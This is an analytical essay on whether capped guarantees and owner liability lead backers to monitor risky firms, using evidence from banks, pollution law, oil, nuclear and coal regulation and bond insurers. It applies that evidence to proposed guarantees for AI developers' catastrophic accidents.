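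Full guarantees can't show how a cap affects monitoring, because the guarantor's loss grows with every unpaid dollar. Only about 5 percent of the loans had partial guarantees. Some limited guarantees also look like full ones in the data, because when a parent will guarantee only part of a bank's lending, the bank may make two loans, one with a full guarantee and one with none. To find out whether lower limits weaken monitoring, researchers would need to compare otherwise similar firms whose parents had accepted different limits.

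One legal reason to limit a guarantee, which Beyhaghi mentions, is that under US insolvency law creditors can challenge a guarantee that leaves the guarantor with more liabilities than assets.

### When the guarantor runs the firm

A small-business owner who guarantees the firm's bank loan has no need to monitor the firm, because the owner already knows what it is doing and makes its decisions. The guarantee works by making bad decisions more expensive for the owner.

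Hoshi and Shibuya, in *Personal Guarantees on Bank Loans and SMEs' Risk-taking*, studied what happened when Japan began to move away from personal guarantees by managers. In 2014, managers had guaranteed more than 80 percent of loans to small and medium-sized firms. New guidelines that February urged lenders not to ask for a guarantee if a firm kept its assets separate from the manager's, had sound finances and disclosed its accounts promptly. The Japan Finance Corporation, a state-owned lender, then let firms that met these conditions choose between a personal guarantee and closer monitoring by the lender. About 40 percent of its new loans over the next two years had no guarantee.

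Hoshi and Shibuya's model explains why a personal guarantee may make managers too cautious. A manager who owns a third of the firm receives a third of any profit but has to repay the whole loan if the firm fails. Suppose the loan is 100 million yen, an ordinary success brings in 125 million yen and a failure brings in nothing. The manager can take a gamble that makes both a great success and a failure more likely. The gamble raises the expected return if a great success would bring in at least 250 million yen, but a manager who has given a personal guarantee would refuse it unless a great success would bring in at least 450 million yen.

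The results partly fit the model. Between 2016 and 2020, firms that had borrowed entirely without personal guarantees were 3 percentage points more likely to default than firms whose loans were all guaranteed, after adjusting for credit ratings and other characteristics. Hoshi and Shibuya also report that the surviving firms without guarantees became more profitable, as they would if their managers had taken worthwhile risks. But the estimated gain is only about 0.25% of sales, and is too imprecise to rule out no effect. They found no clear change in investment in intangible assets, which they also treated as a sign of risk-taking.

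Because the borrowers chose their own type of loan, even the result for defaults is hard to interpret. Firms with better credit ratings were more likely to borrow without a guarantee. But among firms with the same rating, managers who privately expected trouble had good reason to avoid personal liability, and their firms would have defaulted more often even if the guarantee didn't change anyone's behavior. Hoshi and Shibuya cite research by Mayordomo and co-authors that also found fewer defaults among firms with personal guarantees, but no difference in the surviving firms' performance.

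### Do personal guarantees mark risky borrowers or safe ones?

Reza and Douglas (2024), in *Moral Hazard Models Do Explain the Use of Personal Guarantees*, examined 946 US companies from a 2003 survey of small businesses. Owners had given personal guarantees in 58 percent of them, most often when the company was small or had a poor credit score. Earlier studies had found that guarantees made no difference to interest rates or were associated with higher ones. Reza and Douglas attribute this partly to those studies including sole proprietors and partners, who are personally liable for their firms' debts anyway. When they excluded those firms and adjusted for the borrower's risk, interest rates were 0.59 percentage points lower on loans with guarantees.

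They interpret the lower rates as evidence that guarantees make owners behave better, but don't claim to have shown cause and effect. A bank would also charge a lower rate if it could take the owner's house after a default, however the owner behaved.

Duarte, Gama and Gulamhussen (2024) reached a different conclusion in *Owner Guarantees, Observed and Unobserved Risks, and Bank Lending Spreads*, which studied a large European bank's loan contracts during the global financial crisis. Guarantees reduced interest rates for safe firms but not for risky ones. They think owners of safe firms offer guarantees to show that they don't expect to pay, and the bank rewards this information with a lower rate.

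Both accounts could be right, since a bank may demand guarantees from doubtful borrowers while confident owners volunteer them. An AI founder's offer to guarantee accident damages would be harder to interpret than a small-firm owner's offer to guarantee a loan. The owner may have a good idea of whether the firm can repay, but nobody has much experience of estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe. A founder who wrongly believed the risk was negligible would be as willing to sign as one who had made it negligible.

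### Founders and outside investors

Beyhaghi suggests that personal guarantees don't lower the interest rate on loans of $1 million or more because most of the owner's wealth is usually tied up in the firm. If the firm fails, the guarantor becomes poor too. Reza and Douglas similarly find that loans are cheaper when the owner is richer, especially when the owner has given a guarantee and the loan is large compared with the owner's wealth.

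Founders of AI developers may have the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose $18 billion of a founder's $20 billion fortune is in the developer's shares. A catastrophe that destroyed the company would wipe out the shares, so a $10 billion guarantee would pay victims about $2 billion. The guarantee would also add only $2 billion to the $18 billion the founder already stood to lose.

Even so, the founder might respond more strongly than those figures suggest. Losing the last $2 billion would mean losing everything, and the founder could delay a dangerous release without having to discover the danger first or persuade anyone else to act. An outside investor with a $10 billion guarantee could pay the victims five times as much, but would have to take both of those steps. The Japanese results concern people who were already running the firm, so they offer little guidance on how such an investor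 would behave.

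## Do firms run fewer risks when their owners share the losses?

An owner who volunteers a guarantee may already run a safer firm than one who refuses, so comparing their firms may not show whether the guarantee reduced risk. Studying a law that changes what owners can lose avoids much of this problem because the law applies to both. When the US Supreme Court cut parent companies' liability for their subsidiaries' pollution, the subsidiaries polluted more. When Texas made oil and gas producers buy cover for the damage they might cause, small producers' environmental records improved. Studies of US bank shareholders have produced conflicting results, though a large study of the Great Depression found fewer failures among banks whose shareholders faced greater liability.

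### A guarantee built into bank shares

For decades before 1933, most US bank shares carried double liability. If a bank failed and could not repay its depositors, its shareholders lost their shares and also owed up to the shares' par value, the face value fixed when the bank issued them. The owner of a share with a par value of $100 could owe another $100. By 1930 this rule covered every federally chartered bank, and state-chartered banks in 34 states.

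Double liability was in effect a capped guarantee from a bank's owners to its depositors, who had no federal deposit insurance until 1934. According to *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues, 2021), courts widely upheld claims against shareholders, and those who sold their shares after a bank got into trouble were still liable.

Their figures also indicate the size of the cap. In 1928 the average state-chartered bank in their sample owed about $82, mostly to depositors, for every $100 of assets. The other $18 was equity, about half of it par value. Double liability would have raised the owners' maximum loss from $18 to $27, but the extra $9 would have covered only 11 percent of the bank's debts.

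Under double liability, shareholders paid only after a bank failed, so their payments could not keep it open. If these banks failed less often, the most likely reason is that someone behaved differently.

### Careful owners and relaxed depositors

Anderson, Barth and Choi (2018), in *Reducing Moral Hazard at the Expense of Market Discipline*, present a model in which double liability makes shareholders more careful and depositors less watchful. In an invented example of both effects, a bank lends $100 million, with $80 million from depositors and $20 million from its owners. It has promised the depositors $84 million, including interest. It can make careful or risky loans, and either kind may fail completely.

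| | Careful loans | Risky loans |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the loans succeed | 95 percent | 80 percent |
| Amount the bank collects if they do | $110 million | $118 million |
| Owners' expected return with ordinary shares | $24.7 million | $27.2 million |
| Owners' expected return with double liability | $23.7 million | $23.2 million |

The risky loans bring in $94.4 million on average, less than the bank lends. Owners with ordinary shares still prefer them because depositors bear most of the cost of a failure. If the owners would have to pay another $20 million when the bank fails, they no longer prefer the risky loans.

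But that $20 million would also repay depositors about a quarter of their money. In the model, depositors receive news of varying reliability about the bank's loans, and they withdraw if the news is bad and reliable enough. Better-protected depositors wait for more reliable news before withdrawing. The bank is then less likely to lose its funding, so it can take more risk. The model does not show which effect is larger.

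Anderson and colleagues compared banks in New York and New Jersey. State-chartered banks had double liability in New York and ordinary limited liability in New Jersey, while national banks had double liability in both. The researchers measured the gap between state and national banks in each state, then compared the two gaps. This removes general differences between the two states and between the two kinds of charter. All 302 banks belonged to the same Federal Reserve district and followed the same federal rules on capital and reserves.

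Anderson and colleagues found no detectable effect of double liability on how much cash or equity banks held between 1925 and mid-1929. During the Depression, however, banks with limited liability lost an extra 2.75 percent of their deposits every six months, a large difference given that the median bank's deposits were shrinking by 2.79 percent. They conclude that depositors with more protection were slower to withdraw, which may have canceled out the benefit of giving shareholders more to lose.

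The evidence about depositors is stronger than the evidence about risk, because a bank's cash and equity show how well it could absorb losses but not whether it was lending to sound businesses or to property speculators.

### Fewer failures in the Great Depression

Aldunate and colleagues measured risk by how many banks became distressed. They compared about 4,200 state-chartered banks of similar size in neighboring states with different liability rules. They counted a bank as distressed if it closed (even temporarily), sold itself to another bank, or had to raise emergency capital. By February 1933, about 37 percent of the banks with limited liability had become distressed, compared with just under 29 percent of the banks with double liability.

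Like Anderson and colleagues, they found no consistent difference in cash or borrowing before the crash. They infer that banks with limited liability had made riskier loans, or had gambled more after their first losses in the hope of recovering. The 1920s accounts might not have shown either, because they often lumped all loans and securities together.

The two studies also differ on why depositors withdrew their money. Aldunate and colleagues think depositors left limited-liability banks because those banks were in worse condition, not because depositors were watching them more closely. Anderson and colleagues adjusted for each bank's cash and equity, but this would not remove the effect of bad loans that depositors knew about and the accounts did not show.

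The failure study is more convincing on whether liability made banks safer, but it is not conclusive. Adding national banks as a further check on local conditions increased the estimated gap from 8 to 10 percentage points but made it less certain. A gap that large would appear about one time in ten even if liability made no difference. Much of the gap also comes from acquisitions, which were often but not always a sign of distress.

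Other research is mixed. According to Aldunate and colleagues, Grossman found that US states with limited liability had more bank failures in normal times but fewer in crises, while Goodspeed found nearly the reverse for an earlier period. Researchers studying Canada, which phased out double liability after 1934, concluded that weaker liability need not lead to more risk, because depositors held their banks to account, according to Central Banking's *Weaker shareholder liability need not mean more risk-taking, Riksbank paper finds*.

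The disagreement about depositors matters less for an AI guarantee, because accident victims cannot monitor the developer whether or not a guarantee protects them.

### Bankers with less to lose

Two bankers can be subject to the same liability rule while one has far more property at risk. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) uses changes in marriage law to study this difference in New England between 1867 and 1880. A wife's property had traditionally passed to her husband, and his creditors could take it. New laws protected her property from his creditors, but only for couples who married after the law changed. Bankers who married after the change therefore had less family wealth at stake if their bank failed.

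Banks run by these later-married managers borrowed more, made more risky and fraudulent loans, and took longer to admit losses. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The effects were largest for the bankers whose liability had fallen most. Depositors did not offset the effect by watching these banks more closely, perhaps because they did not know when a bank's president had married.

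Caution can do harm if it keeps banks from financing worthwhile projects. Koudijs and colleagues looked for signs of this among about 1,000 manufacturers. They found that firms in areas served by more exposed bankers were just as likely as firms in other areas to adopt steam power, an expensive new technology at the time.

Double liability applied to all of these banks, so both groups of bankers faced the same legal cap, but they differed in how much wealth was available to pay. An AI founder could likewise weaken a guarantee by moving property into a trust.

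Anderson, Choi and Rhee also found that, in the Panic of 1893, banks whose presidents had more personal liability were more cautious and less likely to suffer runs or fail. Like the Japanese findings on managers' guarantees, these results are more relevant to founders than to outside investors.

### Unlimited liability in California

*Choosing To Fail* (Anderson, Calomiris and Rhee, 2026) compares national banks with California state banks after the same panic. Shareholders in national banks had capped double liability, while shareholders in California state banks had unlimited liability. California's rule resembled an uncapped proportional share, because someone who owned 5 percent of a company owed 5 percent of its unpaid debts, however large they became.

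California bankers often closed their banks before regulators or creditors forced them to. These voluntary closures depended on how much liability the managers faced, how rich they were and how risky the local economy was, rather than on ordinary measures of a bank's health. At national banks, managers' personal exposure had less influence, and voluntary closures looked more like forced ones.

This is the most direct comparison of capped and unlimited exposure, and it suggests that unlimited exposure gives managers a stronger reason to stop early. Stopping early also made the downturn worse, because the closed banks no longer made loans. California state banks may have differed from national banks in other ways, so the liability rule might not explain the whole contrast.

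A backer with unlimited liability for an AI developer might also want to close the company early. In banking, an orderly closure can limit depositors' losses. Closing an AI developer would stop it from training more dangerous models, but could not retrieve a model that thieves had already copied.

### The Supreme Court limits parents' liability for pollution

Parent companies resemble an outside AI guarantor more closely than bank presidents do. The Superfund law, which Congress passed in 1980, makes owners and operators of toxic sites pay to clean them up, even after the sites have closed. If a subsidiary couldn't pay, the government could try to collect from its parent as an "operator", but Congress had not defined when a parent counted as one.

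Federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent company owed cleanup costs for its subsidiary's pollution. Some held the parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary or had the power to. Others required grounds for setting aside limited liability, such as fraud. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, decided in June 1998, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the broader tests. It held that a parent owes cleanup costs only if it abused the corporate form or operated the polluting facility itself, and that ordinary supervision, such as approving budgets, does not make it liable.

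Before the decision, a parent in the areas with broad tests could owe the whole cost of a cleanup that its subsidiary couldn't afford, with no cap. Afterwards, it could usually lose only its investment in the subsidiary. Cleanups cost $43 million on average, but the largest claims were for billions.

Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used the decision as a natural experiment. They studied the plants of 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003. About half the records came from areas where the decision reduced parents' liability, and the rest from areas where courts already used the narrow test. Their main comparison was between plants with the same parent and between plants using the same chemicals, so that a change in one company's finances or in the regulation of one chemical would not distort the results.

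In the five years after the decision, toxic ground pollution rose by 5 to 9 percent at plants in the affected areas relative to other plants. The exact size of the increase is uncertain because almost 85 percent of the records showed no ground pollution, which makes a percentage change hard to define. But pollution rose among plants that were already polluting the ground, and, less clearly, the number of plants doing so also rose.

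The plants seem to have spent less on prevention. Changes to production that reduce waste, such as modifying equipment, fell by 15 to 17 percent, but improvements in everyday practices, such as record keeping, did not change detectably. This fits with a parent being more likely to decide whether a subsidiary buys new equipment than how it keeps its records.

### Could something else explain the pollution?

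Akey and Appel found no clear change in output or employment, so higher production does not appear to explain the increase in pollution. Plants in the same areas without a parent company did not pollute more, as they probably would have if a local boom or a shift in public attitudes had caused the increase. The results also held when the comparison included only plants in neighboring states.

Akey and Appel also added up each parent's pollution across plants in the same industry, to check whether companies had merely moved their most polluting work from unaffected areas to affected ones without changing total pollution. The total still rose at companies with at least one affected plant, although by less than in the main comparison.

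Weaker enforcement is harder to rule out. The Environmental Protection Agency may have been less willing to pursue a nearly bankrupt subsidiary once it could no longer collect from the parent. The increase in pollution was concentrated in subsidiaries with poor credit scores. The theory predicts this, because a parent's liability matters only when its subsidiary can't pay, but weaker enforcement would produce the same pattern. The parents' lower liability was the original cause either way, but if it worked through weaker enforcement, the parents weren't responding directly to their own potential losses.

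The response to *Bestfoods* is still the best evidence that a parent's exposure affects how safely its subsidiary operates. As with an AI guarantee, the liable company was separate from the one causing the harm, and the bill could exceed the subsidiary's assets. The effect was fairly small, perhaps because other laws still regulated the plants' waste. A capped guarantee would probably have a weaker effect than the uncapped liability that *Bestfoods* removed, unless the cap was high enough to cover most cleanups.

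### Texas makes oil producers buy cover

An abandoned oil well can contaminate groundwater if nobody plugs it. A small producer can take the profits while the well is pumping and go bankrupt before it has to pay for plugging, which leaves the state with an orphan well.

In 2001 Texas began requiring oil and gas producers to buy private cover for damage they could not pay for themselves. According to the American Economic Association, providers based the price on a producer's safety record and its ability to pay environmental costs. A producer with few assets and a poor record therefore had to pay more to stay in business.

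Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that small producers' environmental outcomes improved substantially and their oil and gas production fell. Larger companies with better environmental records took over most of the lost production. Some expensive production stopped altogether, and Boomhower thinks it may have been doing more harm than good.

The Texas policy differs from double liability and the Superfund law because an outside company, rather than the owner, took on the extra exposure. Its exposure was capped because a bond or insurance policy pays only up to a stated amount. The price of the cover worked much like a risk-based guarantee fee.

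Part of the improvement came from production moving to better companies, which does not require anyone to monitor the worse ones. A similar requirement for AI would favor developers with rich backers. In Texas, the larger companies also had better records, but nobody has shown that the richest AI developers are the safest. If a small, careful developer could not find a guarantor and a large, reckless one took over its customers, the requirement could make accidents more likely.

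### From frequent harms to rare catastrophes

Owners in these studies had some experience of the losses they were trying to avoid. Bankers had lived through earlier panics, and factories reported each year how many pounds of each chemical they released. A backer without such experience might dismiss the risk of an AI catastrophe, and raising its liability from $10 billion to $100 billion would then barely change its behavior.

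A company that understands the harm it could cause may still not expect to pay for it. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales examined internal documents from DuPont, a chemical company whose pollution eventually cost it around $1 billion. They concluded that polluting had been a rational choice for DuPont because it was unlikely to be caught, even if prevention would have cost less than the damage to people's health. A guarantee would not have helped, because DuPont could already afford to pay. The same problem could arise if an AI system contributed to a disaster but victims could not prove which developer's model was responsible.

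The amounts at stake also differ. Double liability could increase bank owners' maximum loss by about half, measured by book equity. A $10 billion guarantee would add less than 1 percent to what Anthropic's shareholders could lose at the company's $1.5 trillion offering price. Increasing their possible loss by half would take a $750 billion guarantee. The comparison is rough because one figure uses book values and the other a market price, but it suggests that the banking results do not support small guarantees from investors who already own a large part of a rich developer. The results are more relevant to a parent that puts its AI work in a subsidiary with $50 million, where a $10 billion guarantee would multiply the parent's possible loss about 200 times.

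The banking studies also mostly measured how often banks got into trouble, rather than how much depositors lost when they did. They therefore do not test whether owners whose liability is capped try to limit losses beyond the cap.

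## Where has the law accepted capped parent guarantees, and were they paid?

US law accepts capped guarantees in several risky industries, and the one for hazardous-waste sites closely resembles a guarantee for AI accidents. Regulators have sometimes hoped that guarantors would monitor the firms they backed, but have mostly required only proof that they could pay. Guarantees have been least reliable when the guarantor's wealth depended on the same industry as the firm it backed. This is a problem for AI because a developer's main backers often own its shares and sell it computing power.

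| Guarantee | What it pays for | Most the guarantor can owe |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous-waste sites | Injuries and property damage to outsiders | A stated sum, which can be as low as $1 million per accident |
| Undercapitalized banks | Restoring the bank's capital | 5 percent of the bank's assets, or the shortfall if that is smaller |
| Nuclear plants | Running costs and safe shutdown | A sum stated in each agreement |
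| Offshore oil leases | Plugging wells and removing platforms | A sum, or a list of duties, that the regulator approves |

### A guarantee for accident victims

Since 1982 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has required companies that treat, store or dispose of hazardous waste to show that they could pay people injured by their sites. At first companies could do this by buying insurance or proving that they had enough money themselves. In 1984 and 1985 many insurers stopped covering pollution or charged far more for it. In response, EPA's *Standards Applicable to Owners and Operators of Hazardous Waste Treatment* (1986) also allowed a guarantee from a parent company. AI developers face a similar shortage of insurance today.

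The Code of Federal Regulations' *Liability requirements* sets the current minimums. A site needs $1 million of cover for each sudden accident, such as an explosion, and $2 million for all sudden accidents in a year. Landfills and waste ponds also need $3 million for each gradual accident, such as a leak into groundwater, and $6 million for all gradual accidents in a year. These sums exclude legal defense costs.

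EPA set these minimums in 1982, and prices have more than tripled since then. A $1 million guarantee therefore puts less than a third as much of the parent's money at risk, in real terms, as it did then. A fixed cap on an AI guarantee could become outdated much faster if newer models can do more harm.

The guarantor has to pass a financial test. It needs a tangible net worth (which excludes assets such as patents and goodwill) of at least $10 million and at least six times the yearly cover. It also needs either an investment-grade bond rating or working capital of six times the cover, and enough of its assets must be in the United States. Under this test, a $10 billion AI guarantee would require a tangible net worth of $60 billion. The guarantor files accounts only once a year, so if its finances collapsed in January, it might not have to disclose it until March of the following year.

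Nobody can name the victims in advance, so the rule has the guarantor make its promise to "any and all third parties" whom the site injures. If the site's owner fails to pay a court judgment or a settlement, the guarantor must pay it up to the limit. Victims have to enforce the promise themselves because EPA cannot. EPA accepts a guarantee only if officials in the relevant states confirm that it is enforceable there. At least one state told EPA that a company giving such a guarantee would have to qualify as an insurer, according to EPA's *Liability Requirements for Hazardous Waste Facilities; Corporate Guarantee* (1987).

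A guarantor can cancel only after the site's owner has found other cover that EPA approves. Even so, someone whose injury is discovered late could go uncompensated. Many pollution policies pay only for claims made while the policy is in force, and may exclude injuries that happened before it began. If such a policy replaced a guarantee, the old guarantor might owe nothing for a past injury and the new insurer might not cover it. EPA recognized this gap but thought it would arise too rarely to justify another rule. The gap could be more serious for AI, since thieves might misuse a stolen model years after the theft. An AI guarantee could close it by covering every model the developer trained during the guarantee's term, whenever the harm occurred.

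### Did EPA expect the parent to monitor?

In 1986, EPA began accepting guarantees from parents that directly owned at least half of the subsidiary's voting stock, partly because such a parent was well placed to make the site follow the rules. Some commenters feared that parents would be swamped by lawsuits, as insurers had been. EPA replied that a parent would have "a strong interest" in making sure its subsidiary had adequate safety measures and pollution monitoring, but it did not require parents to carry out inspections.

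Two years later EPA also accepted guarantees from corporate grandparents, sister companies and firms with a "substantial business relationship" with the site's owner. EPA's *Standards Applicable to Owners and Operators of Hazardous Waste Treatment* (1988) gives the example of a customer that pays the site to take its waste. EPA required a business relationship because courts may refuse to enforce a promise given for nothing in return. That reason is legally sound, but a customer may know little about how the site operates and have no power to change it.

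The two versions would allow different guarantors for AI developers. Amazon can own no more than 12 percent of Anthropic, and most of its shares carry no vote, so it would fail the 1986 ownership test. Under the 1988 rule, a large supplier of chips or computing power would probably qualify. The later version would make guarantors easier to find, but many would have less control over the developer.

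The small sums also make EPA's hopes for monitoring look optimistic. Halving a 1 percent yearly chance of having to pay $3 million would save a guarantor $15,000 a year on average, which would not pay for a full-time inspector. A parent may still watch its subsidiary closely because it owns the business. Good public evidence on how often victims have collected under these guarantees is hard to find.

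### A parent's promise to restore a bank's capital

Banks must fund part of their lending with their owners' money, called capital, which absorbs losses before depositors do. When a bank's capital falls below the legal minimum, the bank must give its regulator a plan to rebuild it. Under the U.S. Code's *Banks and Banking*, the regulator cannot accept the plan unless every company that controls the bank guarantees that the bank will follow it. The guarantee lasts until the bank has had adequate capital, on average, in each of four consecutive quarters.

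The parent's liability is capped at 5 percent of the bank's assets, which is $500 million for a bank with $10 billion in assets. If that bank needs $200 million, the parent owes the full amount, but if it needs $2 billion, the parent owes $500 million and the federal deposit insurance fund may have to bear some of the rest.

The law fixes the 5 percent cap when the bank first falls below the minimum, but it measures the shortfall later, when the bank fails to follow its plan. A parent that lets a $200 million shortfall grow to $400 million therefore owes twice as much. Once the shortfall passes the $500 million cap, the guarantee gives the parent no further reason to stop the losses.

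A percentage cap rises with the bank's assets, unlike EPA's fixed sums. This suits banks because a bank with more assets can generally lose more. But an AI developer's assets are a poor guide to the harm it could do. Under this formula, a start-up with $1 billion in assets would need a guarantee of only $50 million, even if its model were as dangerous as a richer rival's.

Congress made the regulator responsible for monitoring, and it must "closely monitor" the bank's condition and its progress with the plan. If the parent refuses to sign, the regulator has to take stronger action, such as making the bank sell new shares, restricting its growth or dismissing its directors. The parent can still refuse if the bank is no longer worth saving. Asking for a guarantee at this stage makes sense for banks that weaken gradually, but an AI developer could cause a catastrophe before anyone had reason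 to ask.

Even a regulator can struggle to collect from a parent. After AmTrust Bank in Ohio failed in December 2009, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation claimed more than $500 million from the bank's bankrupt parent. It argued that the parent had committed to maintaining the bank's capital by accepting a regulator's order. A jury disagreed, and a federal appeals court upheld the verdict in 2012. The case shows how much can depend on the exact wording of a promise, though it did not involve a guarantee under the 5 percent rule.

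### Nuclear plants: paying for safety before an accident

A company whose only large asset is a nuclear plant may run short of money when electricity prices fall or the plant has to close for repairs. Its parent often signs a support agreement to reassure the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, promising money up to a stated sum that the company can use for safe operation or an orderly shutdown. Accident victims rely mainly on a separate system of insurance and shared payments by reactor operators.

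The commission has its own inspectors, so it mainly wants money from the parent. But that money can also prevent accidents if it stops a struggling owner from neglecting maintenance. A similar agreement might be useful for AI, because if a developer went bankrupt, somebody would still have to pay the staff who kept its most dangerous models from being stolen. That cost is much easier to estimate than the damage from a catastrophe, so capping the guarantee for it would do less harm.

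The value of these agreements also depends on the parent's finances. FirstEnergy Solutions had promised up to $400 million to the subsidiary that owned its nuclear plants in Ohio and Pennsylvania. Low electricity prices hurt both companies, and they filed for bankruptcy together in March 2018. The plants kept running, but the parent's promise was worth less than it had seemed.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, uses the nuclear industry to defend a cap on AI developers' liability. Trout argues that a cap well above a company's wealth sacrifices little deterrence, because the company can never pay more than it has, and that compulsory insurance up to the cap would improve on the present position. Trout also doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful, though it might make them do less. This argument does not support a low cap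 for a rich guarantor. Alphabet could pay far more than $10 billion, so capping its guarantee there would give up some of the incentive a higher limit could provide.

### Limited guarantees for offshore oil

Companies that drill in US federal waters must eventually plug their wells and remove their platforms. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) can demand financial backing in case they fail to. It used to require a third-party guarantor to ensure that every company with rights in a lease met its obligations. A 2024 rule dropped that requirement. According to the law firm Bracewell's *BOEM Finalizes Long-Awaited Overhaul of Offshore Oil and Gas Financial Assurance Regulations*, a guarantor could now limit its promise to a set amount or specific duties, if BOEM agreed.

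The change made it easier to find a guarantor, but it also made the guarantor's role less about answering for the operator's conduct and more about paying a bill. According to another firm's summary, Liskow's *BOEM's New Financial Assurance Requirements for Federal Oil & Gas Leases*, BOEM would judge a guarantor by its credit rating. A good rating suggests that the guarantor can pay but not that it understands offshore safety.

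BOEM expected its new rule, *Risk Management and Financial Assurance for OCS Lease and Grant Obligations* (2024), to bring in $6.9 billion of extra backing. But according to Liskow, the rule never fully took effect because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would revise the rule. Industry groups and several states had also challenged the rule in court.

The replacement, which BOEM proposed in March 2026, would cut the required backing by about $6.2 billion. BOEM's *Risk Management and Financial Assurance for OCS Lease and Grant Obligations* (2026) describes three main ways it would do so:

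- A company could avoid providing extra backing with a credit rating of BB−, three steps below the current minimum of BBB−.
- It could also avoid it if a previous owner of the lease had that rating, because previous owners can remain liable for the clean-up.
- Where BOEM still demanded backing, the amount would have a 50 percent chance of covering the full cost, down from 70 percent.

The second change would make the government rely on companies that have already sold the lease. These companies may have plenty of money and good reason to choose a responsible buyer, but they usually have little control over the site after the sale. Under the third change, the backing would have about an even chance of falling short, although the oil company would still owe the rest.

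Public comments on the proposal closed in May 2026. Two months later the Interior Department merged BOEM with the bureau that enforces offshore safety and estimates clean-up costs. Critics said the merger undid a reform made after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*).

### Caps that disappear after misconduct

Under a separate law, the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, the company responsible for an offshore well must pay the full cost of removing spilled oil, but its liability for other damage is capped. The cap was $75 million when the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded. It does not apply if the company or its contractors caused the spill through gross negligence, willful misconduct or a breach of federal safety rules. BP chose not to rely on the cap, and a federal judge found in 2014 that it had been grossly negligent. The disaster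 cost BP more than $60 billion.

Under the act, a guarantor never owes more than the sum it promised, however reckless the company was. It can also refuse to pay if the company's willful misconduct caused the spill, so victims may lose the guarantee in some of the worst cases.

An AI guarantee could do the opposite and raise the guarantor's cap after misconduct. Suppose a guarantor normally owes up to $10 billion, but up to $100 billion if a court finds the developer grossly negligent. Suppose also that, without monitoring, there is a 1 percent yearly chance of a $1 trillion accident, and a fifth of such accidents would involve gross negligence. The guarantor's expected payment is then $280 million a year. If monitoring halves the risk and prevents gross negligence, the expected payment falls to $50 million. Monitoring saves the guarantor $230 million a year, compared with $50 million under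 a fixed $10 billion cap.

The benefit is large because the guarantor can avoid the higher cap by keeping the developer from serious misconduct. As with Shavell's negligence rule, this works best if everyone knows in advance what counts as misconduct. If the guarantor thinks a court will call any catastrophe gross negligence, it effectively faces a $100 billion cap and may refuse to sign.

A cap that rose only after the guarantor's own misconduct would be easier to accept, but it could discourage monitoring. A guarantor that had read an alarming safety report and done nothing would be more likely to face the higher cap than one that had never asked for the report. The contract could avoid this by requiring specific inspections and raising the cap if the guarantor skipped them.

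### Coal companies that backed themselves

US coal companies must restore the land they mine and show beforehand that money will be available for the work. Most buy a bond from an outside company or put up collateral. Some states also let a financially strong company rely on its own promise, known as a self-bond. No one else backs a self-bond, so it shows what an unsecured promise is worth when the company and its industry decline together.

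Three of the largest coal companies, Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, went bankrupt between August 2015 and April 2016. They had about $2 billion of self-bonds, according to *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018) by GAO, Congress's audit agency. *Now is the time to end self bonding*, by the campaign group WORC, puts the total at $2.3 billion. The Center on Global Energy Policy gives figures for what the companies offered Wyoming during their bankruptcies.

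| Company | Clean-up costs in Wyoming | Amount offered | Share of the costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | $411 million | $67 million | 16 percent |
| Arch | $486 million | $75 million | 15 percent |
| Peabody | $790 million | $127 million | 16 percent |

These deals turned out better than their terms suggest. GAO puts the Alpha figure at $61 million and explains that it was a high-priority claim in case the company closed for good. In return, the state agreed not to enforce its self-bonding rules until Alpha had reorganized its debts. Alpha replaced its self-bond about 17 months after Wyoming first ordered it to. By October 2017, the three companies had replaced, or were expected to replace, all their self-bonds with other forms of backing.

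The public probably avoided a large loss, but only because the companies survived. If Alpha had closed for good, Wyoming might have received little more than its priority claim. The state ordered Alpha to find better backing in 2015, but the company went bankrupt before it did. Wyoming then let it keep mining without valid backing, because the income from mining was the best hope of paying for the clean-up. A government could face the same dilemma after an AI accident if victims' compensation depended on the developer staying in business.

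Wyoming still considered Arch strong enough to self-bond as it entered bankruptcy, according to Audubon's *Here’s the Ugly Mess Coal’s Decline Could Leave Behind*. A loophole let the company meet the state's financial test by submitting a healthier subsidiary's accounts instead of its own. Its own accounts had reportedly failed the test since 2012.

Outside guarantors can also fail. GAO reports that Alabama held $760,000 in bonds from a guarantor that became insolvent, and had collected only $127,000 by May 2017. GAO still considers such bonds less risky than self-bonds, and recommended that Congress end self-bonding for coal mines. The federal government had already ended it for metal mines on public land in 2001, reasoning that a company strong enough to self-bond should be able to get other backing.

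### Guarantors that fell together

Bond insurers guarantee that investors will receive the interest and principal they are owed. The two largest, Ambac and MBIA, had top credit ratings and insured more than $1 trillion of debt before the 2008 financial crisis, according to Semafor. They had built their reputations insuring bonds issued by American cities, which rarely default, and later expanded into mortgage-backed securities. When house prices fell across the country, many of those securities failed at once. The insurers lost their top ratings, and so did the bonds they had insured.

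Suppose an insurer has $10 billion and has guaranteed 100 bonds of $1 billion each, with a 1 percent yearly chance of default on each. If the defaults are independent, it expects to pay for one bond a year and will almost never pay for more than ten. But if a single event causes 20 of the bonds to default, its money covers only half the loss.

Wisconsin's insurance regulator suspended payments on Ambac's most troubled policies in March 2010. When payments resumed in 2012, policyholders at first received 25 cents in cash for each dollar of an approved claim. Ambac and MBIA specialized in judging credit and had a great deal to lose, but they still misjudged a risk that most of the market also misjudged. A guarantor of AI accidents could make a similar mistake.

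In China, the guarantors were often ordinary companies that backed each other's loans. If two companies guarantee each other, a bank may think it has two separate sources of repayment when one failure could ruin both. Longer chains of guarantees can spread the damage to companies that never dealt with the original borrower.

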